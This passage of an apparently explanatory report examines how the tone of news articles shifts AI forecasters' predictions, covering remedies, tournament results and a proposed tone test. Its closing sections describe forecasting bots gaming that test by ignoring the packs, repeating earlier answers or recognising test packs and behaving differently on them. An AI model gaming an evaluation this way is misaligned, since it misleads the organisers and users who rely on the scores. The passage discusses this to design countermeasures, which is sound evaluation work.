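The internal adjustment seems to have raised the model's threshold for giving a positive answer. The average return after positive answers rose from 0.95 to 1.05 percent, while the average loss after negative answers shrank from 0.94 to 0.67 percent. This helps against general optimism, but the model may have remained just as sensitive to whether a report of the same facts was upbeat or gloomy. Chen and colleagues also measured answers of "positive" or "negative" rather than stated probabilities. A tester could turn the feature down in steps and measure the tone effect and the fact effect at each step.

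Another experiment in the paper illustrates why the fact effect matters. The model chose between two projects with the same risk, one of which was worth more. Turning up a feature for risk aversion never changed its correct choice, but prompting the model to be more and more risk-averse eventually made it choose the worse project, even though risk was irrelevant.

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) developed a related method, VALIGN. They rewrote moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas to emphasize different values, shorter or longer time horizons, or more vivid consequences. VALIGN prompts the model to step back from how a dilemma is presented and rely on its core values. It also shifts the model's internal state toward a direction taken from the model's own description of those values, and removes the directions that respond most to vividness and time horizon. The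 table shows how often rewording changed the model's decision.

| Model | All framings, no remedy | All framings, VALIGN | All framings, told to be objective | Vivid wording, no remedy | Plain paraphrase, no remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 13.2% | 50.7% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 8.6% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 21.1% | 53.1% | 14.0% | 14.0% |

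Of the three kinds of framing, vivid wording is the closest to emotional tone, and it changed decisions no more often than a plain paraphrase did. So most of VALIGN's success concerns other kinds of framing. The instruction to be objective may have made the answers erratic rather than more sensitive to framing, since random answers to a two-way choice would change about half the time.

VALIGN could also make a forecaster less responsive to deadlines, because it removes directions linked to "right now" and "in the long run". The deadline is often the most important part of a forecasting question. A low rate of changed decisions wouldn't rule out this problem, since a model that always chose the same option would never change its decision.

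### Considering the opposite wording

Users of closed commercial models can't adjust internal features, but they can ask the model to consider another wording. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) used this approach to reduce bias in answers to questions about social groups. The model answers a question, rewrites the question with the opposite framing, writes a guideline for treating both versions fairly, and then revises its answer. This takes four calls to the model per question.

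On a test of social stereotypes, the method reduced the difference between positively and negatively framed questions by an average of 92 percent across eight models. The right answer to many of these questions was "Unknown", so making models more cautious would also have made them more consistent. The reduction was smaller on a test of harmful replies, where the difference for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 3.1 to 1.7 percentage points.

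For forecasting, a simpler version may be enough. The system rewrites each article in the opposite tone, makes a separate forecast from each version, and averages the log odds. In the truce example, forecasts of 0.38 and 0.27 average to 0.32 regardless of which version the journalist wrote. This works only if the rewrite keeps the facts and reverses the tone by the right amount. Averaging also removes any evidence the original tone contained.

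### Rewriting the news neutrally

The most obvious remedy is to remove the emotional wording before the forecaster reads the article. A model can rewrite the article in neutral language or reduce it to a list of facts. This works with any forecaster, and people can see what has changed by reading the result.

Models aren't very good at rewriting news neutrally. Liu's models left most of the planted slant in place, and the models that Belem and colleagues tested often made hedged statements sound certain. It is safer to ask for a list of facts, each with its source and degree of certainty, and to have a separate model compare the list with the original. Even perfect rewriting won't help a forecaster that barely responds to facts, such as Phi in Khaybullina's experiment.

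Neutral rewriting can also delete useful evidence. In the example of the 1,000 bridges, a forecaster that used tone correctly had an expected Brier score of 0.203, and one that ignored it scored 0.210. A forecaster that overreacted, answering 0.45 after alarmed articles and 0.20 after calm ones, would score 0.205, so a perfect rewriter that removed the tone would worsen its score to 0.210. With these numbers, removing tone helps only if the forecaster moves its log odds more than about twice as far as it should. If tone carries no information, removing it helps any forecaster that reacts to it.

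A partial correction can keep some of that information. The system makes one forecast from the original article and one from the neutral version, then calculates

final log odds = neutral log odds + w × (original log odds − neutral log odds).

A weight w of 0 removes the response to tone, and a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. If the neutral forecast is 0.32 and the alarmed one is 0.38, a weight of 0.5 gives 0.35. The tester can choose the weight that would have given the best forecasts on past questions. This method doubles the number of forecasts and requires a large archive of resolved questions. Without such an archive, choosing a low weight for outlets that always sound alarmed would be more prudent than guessing how informative their tone is.

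### Keeping the fact effect

A remedy should reduce the effect of tone without making the forecaster less responsive to relevant facts. The next table shows invented results for the truce forecaster, in log odds. The relevant fact is the number of ceasefire violations.

| System | Tone effect | Fact effect | Tone-to-fact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Halving all log odds | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
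| Rewriting that often drops the number | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Rewriting that keeps the number | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

Halving the log odds makes the forecaster appear less sensitive to tone only because it responds less to everything. The rewriting that drops the number has the smallest tone effect and a better ratio than before, but it loses most of the response to the violations. Only the last remedy is acceptable. A tester could require in advance that the upper confidence limit for the tone effect fall below a chosen margin, and that the lower confidence limit for the fact effect stay above, for example, 80 percent of the original effect.

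This test should include the facts that a remedy is most likely to damage. For neutral rewriting, those are hedges and sources, so the tester should compare "may fail" with "will fail", and an official's claim with a confirmed report. With the remedy in place, a system could still respond to numbers but ignore these distinctions. The tester should also choose the remedy on one set of questions and confirm the result on another, because the best of ten remedies will probably look better on the first set than it is.

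Where outcomes are known, the remedy shouldn't worsen the Brier score either. Comparing scores is valid only if no article reveals the outcome. Karkar and Chopra's search service sometimes returned articles from after the cutoff date despite instructions to exclude them, and they had to remove those articles. In Lu and Zhang's collection, the articles listed publication dates from 1995 to 2029. Lu and Zhang instead used the date a web crawler collected each article, which is safer when testing a forecaster on past news.

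## What forecasting tournaments can show about tone

Forecasting tournaments use questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no article can reveal the outcome. They are the main public evidence that AI systems forecast well, and a developer may cite a high ranking when someone asks whether a system can handle emotional news. Metaculus FutureEval and ForecastBench compare the accuracy of AI systems with that of skilled people, but neither varies the tone of the news.

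### FutureEval

FutureEval runs in seasons of a few months. In spring 2026, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus (2024) explained that in the first season, each question stayed open for 24 hours and only the last forecast counted, so everyone had roughly the same news.

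For the main comparison, Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals didn't answer. On a yes/no question, it takes the median forecast of each team. The bot team's head-to-head score is then

100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / professionals' probability for it).

If the bots gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.60 and the professionals gave it 0.70, the bots score −15. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

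| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The first five intervals come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. The summer scores come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on December 1. The professionals' lead of 0.26 points is about what a team would gain by assigning the actual outcome a probability of 0.702 rather than 0.700. The p-value was 0.935, so two equally good teams would usually finish further apart. That p-value implies the wide interval in the last row, which means either team could be several points better than the other.

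The near-tie applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, releases 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain that a program generates 250 "dataset" questions from records such as share prices, while the other 250 are "market" questions from prediction platforms. One dataset question is whether expected inflation will be higher in a year than it is today, and one market question is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Entrants on the tournament leaderboard may use any tools. A new entrant waits 50 days for a ranking because shorter records are unreliable.

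Entrants answer different questions at different times, so ForecastBench adjusts each Brier score for question difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the forecast's due date, so an adjusted score below zero means the forecaster beat the market. The leaderboard converts the results to a Brier Index, on which always answering 50 percent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

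In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. For the top system, made by Cassi AI, the one-sided p-value was 0.41. That system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute cautioned that the superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

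Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had worked mostly alone and done little updating, whereas they normally discuss and revise their forecasts. It also said that nobody had checked whether the best systems were copying the market prices that ForecastBench supplies with its market questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, but both objections are reasonable. Bastani and colleagues had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prices it was shown.

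Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that a forecaster that repeated the supplied price would have scored 70.9 on market questions in August, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. So Cassi's system seems to have added something to the supplied price, although it could have looked up a more recent one. Of the 527 forecasters Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price.

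FutureEval's professionals answer the same questions as the bots in the same season, so its results don't depend on old human forecasts. Those results also show that the gap has nearly closed. The best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as skilled people on questions of this kind. Alexander (2026) went slightly further in November, writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 but doesn't appear to have published results by early December.

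### Why a good score doesn't establish robustness

Suppose a forecaster gives the correct probability after neutral news, but alarmed coverage raises its forecast by 0.05 and hopeful coverage lowers it by 0.05. If its search returns one kind or the other at random, its expected Brier score worsens by 0.05² = 0.0025. For a correct probability of 0.30, the expected score rises from 0.2100 to 0.2125.

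The two kinds of coverage lead to forecasts 10 percentage points apart, which could easily change somebody's decision, but these shifts worsen the score by only 0.0025. The gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters, which Bastani and colleagues described as modest in October 2025, was 0.020, eight times as large. Detecting a loss of 0.0025 with 80 percent probability would take about 2,600 questions like this one, even if the tester could compare the forecaster with a copy that always answered 0.30. On FutureEval's scale, the same shifts would lower the score by about half a point per question when the correct probability is 0.50. That is twice the professionals' summer lead, but far less than the uncertainty in that lead.

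Comparing the two forecasts directly is much easier. If random variation gives a single forecast a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the 10-point gap could be estimated with a standard error of about 0.7 points by running each of 99 questions once with alarmed news and once with hopeful news.

Tournament results can't show how a bot's forecast changes with the tone of the news, because each entrant normally forecasts a question from one set of articles. If a bot answers 0.35 after reading alarmed coverage, we don't know what it would have answered after reading hopeful coverage of the same facts. Comparing it with another bot that found calmer articles doesn't help much, since the two bots probably also differ in their models, prompts and searches.

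ForecastBench scores are even less informative about tone than FutureEval scores. The models on its baseline leaderboard receive no news. On the tournament leaderboard, an entrant that copies the market price won't respond to an article's tone, but traders may have already responded to it and moved the price. Good Judgment gives the example of the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures traders became much more confident that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. A forecaster that copied the market would have reproduced the traders' reaction. But the traders were reacting to real news as well as to any alarm in the coverage, so the case doesn't show an effect of tone.

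Many of the market questions are also nearly settled. Dominus found that half had a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1. Suppose tone adds 0.51 to a forecaster's log odds, as in the truce example. A correct forecast of 0.50 rises to 0.62, which worsens the expected Brier score by 0.016. A correct forecast of 0.03 rises to 0.05, which worsens it by only 0.0004. A forecaster could therefore be very sensitive to tone on uncertain questions and still lose little on its average score.

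A high rank is even compatible with a strong response to tone, since using tone sensibly improves the score wherever tone is informative.

### Accuracy that stays the same while forecasts change

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) found a case in which forecasts depended heavily on the supplied news, but average accuracy didn't reveal it. They tested forecasts of share returns and prediction-market events, using five recent models from different companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.20. When the supplied news included one false article, between 74 and 82 percent of the forecasts that had disagreed with the article switched to agree with it, depending on the model. A genuine article in the same position had this effect about a third as often, so adding an article doesn't by itself explain the result.

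Average accuracy barely changed. The forecasts were right more often when the false article happened to point the right way and wrong more often when it didn't, and these effects can nearly cancel out. Suppose a forecaster predicts whether each of 100 shares will rise or fall and gets 52 right. If it then reads an article about each share, with a coin toss deciding which way the article points, and always follows the article, it will get about 50 right. About half of its answers will have changed, but its accuracy will have fallen by only about 2 points.

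On easier questions, the loss of accuracy would be obvious, because a forecaster that normally gets 90 out of 100 right would fall to about 50 if it followed the coin. Accuracy is therefore least useful for detecting this problem on uncertain questions, where people are most likely to want a forecast.

Zhang and Stadie's false articles reported events that had not happened rather than changing the tone of real news, so the 74 to 82 percent figure does not show how large a tone effect would be. The accuracy result is still relevant, because tone could also change many forecasts without lowering the average score much if it pushed them in the right direction as often as the wrong one.

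The size of the response also varied by subject. In a rebuilt version of Alur and colleagues' system, the false article reversed 31 percent of opposing forecasts about sports and 63 percent of those about politics. A single figure for tone sensitivity could hide similar differences, so a tournament that measures it should cover several subjects and report the results for each separately.

### A tone test that a tournament could add

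A tournament already has live questions, a large group of entrants and a way to publish results. To measure sensitivity to tone, the organizers would need to run each entrant on more than one version of the news:

1. Choose yes/no questions with uncertain outcomes, and collect a fixed pack of articles for each.
2. Write neutral, alarmed and hopeful versions of every pack, and check that the facts match. Add a second neutral rewrite as a control, and a neutral pack that omits one important fact.
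3. Run each entrant several times on every pack, in random order and with a fresh session for each run.
4. Publish the tone effect and the fact effect beside the entrant's accuracy.

Leaving out a true fact is safer than inventing one, because an invented fact about a live question could leak and mislead people. The difference between forecasts made with and without the true fact measures the fact effect equally well.

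The accuracy figure should come from the entrant's normal forecast, made with its normal news. Scoring the pack forecasts would penalize an entrant that sensibly uses tone in real articles. Keeping the two separate also gives the organizers time to write the packs, since the packs don't have to contain the very latest news. ForecastBench already prepares its questions ten days before the forecasts are due.

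The next table shows how the results might look for three invented entrants, with both effects in log odds.

| Entrant | Brier score | Tone effect | Fact effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.150 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.150 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.165 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

A and B look identical on an ordinary leaderboard, but B is much more sensitive to tone. C has no tone effect because it hardly uses the packs. The organizers would still need an equivalence test before they could call A robust.

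Both tournaments have done something similar. Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* reported a check of logical consistency alongside the accuracy results for 2024. It used sets of questions in which the probabilities of two events, B and C, should add up to the probability of a third, A. On average, the professionals' probabilities for B and C added up to 1.02 times their probability for A, and the bot team's added up to 1.24 times. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without. Dominus compared 2,916 such pairs and found that the price improved a typical run by 15.7 points on the Brier Index. Paired runs could also test tone if one run received an alarmed version of the news and the other a hopeful version. Both runs would have to omit the price, since an entrant that copied it would appear unaffected by tone.

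Metaculus's own bots are the easiest place to start. In spring, 65 of them used different models or settings with the same prompt, which has a fixed place for a news summary. Metaculus could put a tone-matched summary there without asking outside entrants to change anything. This would show how the models respond to tone with that prompt, which also includes an instruction to give extra weight to the status quo. Other entrants' systems might respond quite differently.

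### Cost

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports paying $8 for one forecast from a commercial system. Testing one entrant with five packs and five runs of each would take 25 forecasts per question, or $200 at that price. If about 190 of a season's 297 questions had yes/no answers, the same share as among the 99 questions the professionals answered, testing the entrant on all of them would cost $38,000, compared with a total prize pool of $50,000 for the spring season.

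This estimate is probably too high, because reading a fixed pack takes much less work than searching hundreds of pages. The organizers could also use all the questions for the alarmed and hopeful packs but only a quarter of them for the other three, which would cut the number of forecasts by almost half. With the variation assumed earlier for the equivalence test, 190 questions and five runs per version would support a margin of about 0.12 in log odds. Reducing the margin to 0.10 would take at least another half season of questions.

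Checking the articles could be the larger expense. Six articles per question, each in four versions, would make 4,560 texts, which would take people 760 hours to check at ten minutes each. Using two articles per question would reduce this to about 250 hours, and every entrant can use the same texts.

### Entrants that search for their own news

A fixed pack doesn't suit every system. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, collected news from several search services and took screenshots of the web pages that would settle a question. Research seems to matter for accuracy. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that winners used about 1.7 research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for other bots, although better builders may also be more thorough in other ways. Turning off an entrant's search and giving it a pack tests only its forecasting step, not the full system ranked on the leaderboard.

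Zhang and Stadie's setup suggests a more realistic test. They collected real news from the two weeks before a cutoff date, removed passages that gave away outcomes, and froze the collection. They then rebuilt two leading forecasting systems to search this archive instead of the web. A tournament could provide three copies of such an archive that differ only in whether the articles about a question have a neutral, alarmed or hopeful tone. The entrants would choose their own searches, so the results would include any effect of tone on what they look up and which articles they keep.

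The archive would have to replace web access completely, because an entrant that could still search the web might find the original articles. Some builders would have to modify their systems, and others might refuse. Organizers could rebuild a system from its published description without the builder's cooperation, but the copy may respond to tone differently from the original. They should label results from packs, archives and rebuilt systems separately, and list entrants that declined as "not tested".

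### Entrants that learn to ignore the packs

Once a leaderboard shows tone sensitivity, bot builders will try to lower it. The simplest way is to ignore the supplied news and forecast from the question alone. A bot that does this will also have a low fact effect, as entrant C does in the table. The organizers shouldn't award a prize for the lowest tone effect, because a bot that always answered 0.50 would win it. They could instead require a minimum fact effect before reporting that a bot passed the tone test.

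An entrant could also recognize a question it had seen before and repeat its first answer for all the packs. This would eliminate both the tone effect and the fact effect. A more careful cheat might compare the packs and change its answer when a fact is missing but not when only the adjectives differ. To prevent this, the organizers would have to run the entrants' code themselves and erase its memory between runs.

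If they can't do that, they could give each entrant one randomly chosen tone per question. They would then be comparing forecasts of different questions, which vary far more than two forecasts of the same question. If an entrant's log odds vary between questions with a standard deviation of 1.5, measuring its tone effect equally well would take about 35 times as many questions. Averaging over many entrants would be more practical. If half of 200 bots read the alarmed pack and half read the hopeful one, the results would give an estimate of how sensitive the bots are as a group, but wouldn't identify which ones are robust.

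The same arrangement would work for the professionals, who can't forget one version before reading another. Ten people are too few to give a precise answer on any one question, but over a season they could provide a human comparison for the bots.

Builders might also train their systems to recognize test packs and remove emotional language only from those. Organizers could make this harder by changing the writers, outlets and style of the packs each season. They could also mix in packs of unaltered articles and count those forecasts toward the accuracy score, so that an entrant that treated every pack as a test would risk losing points.
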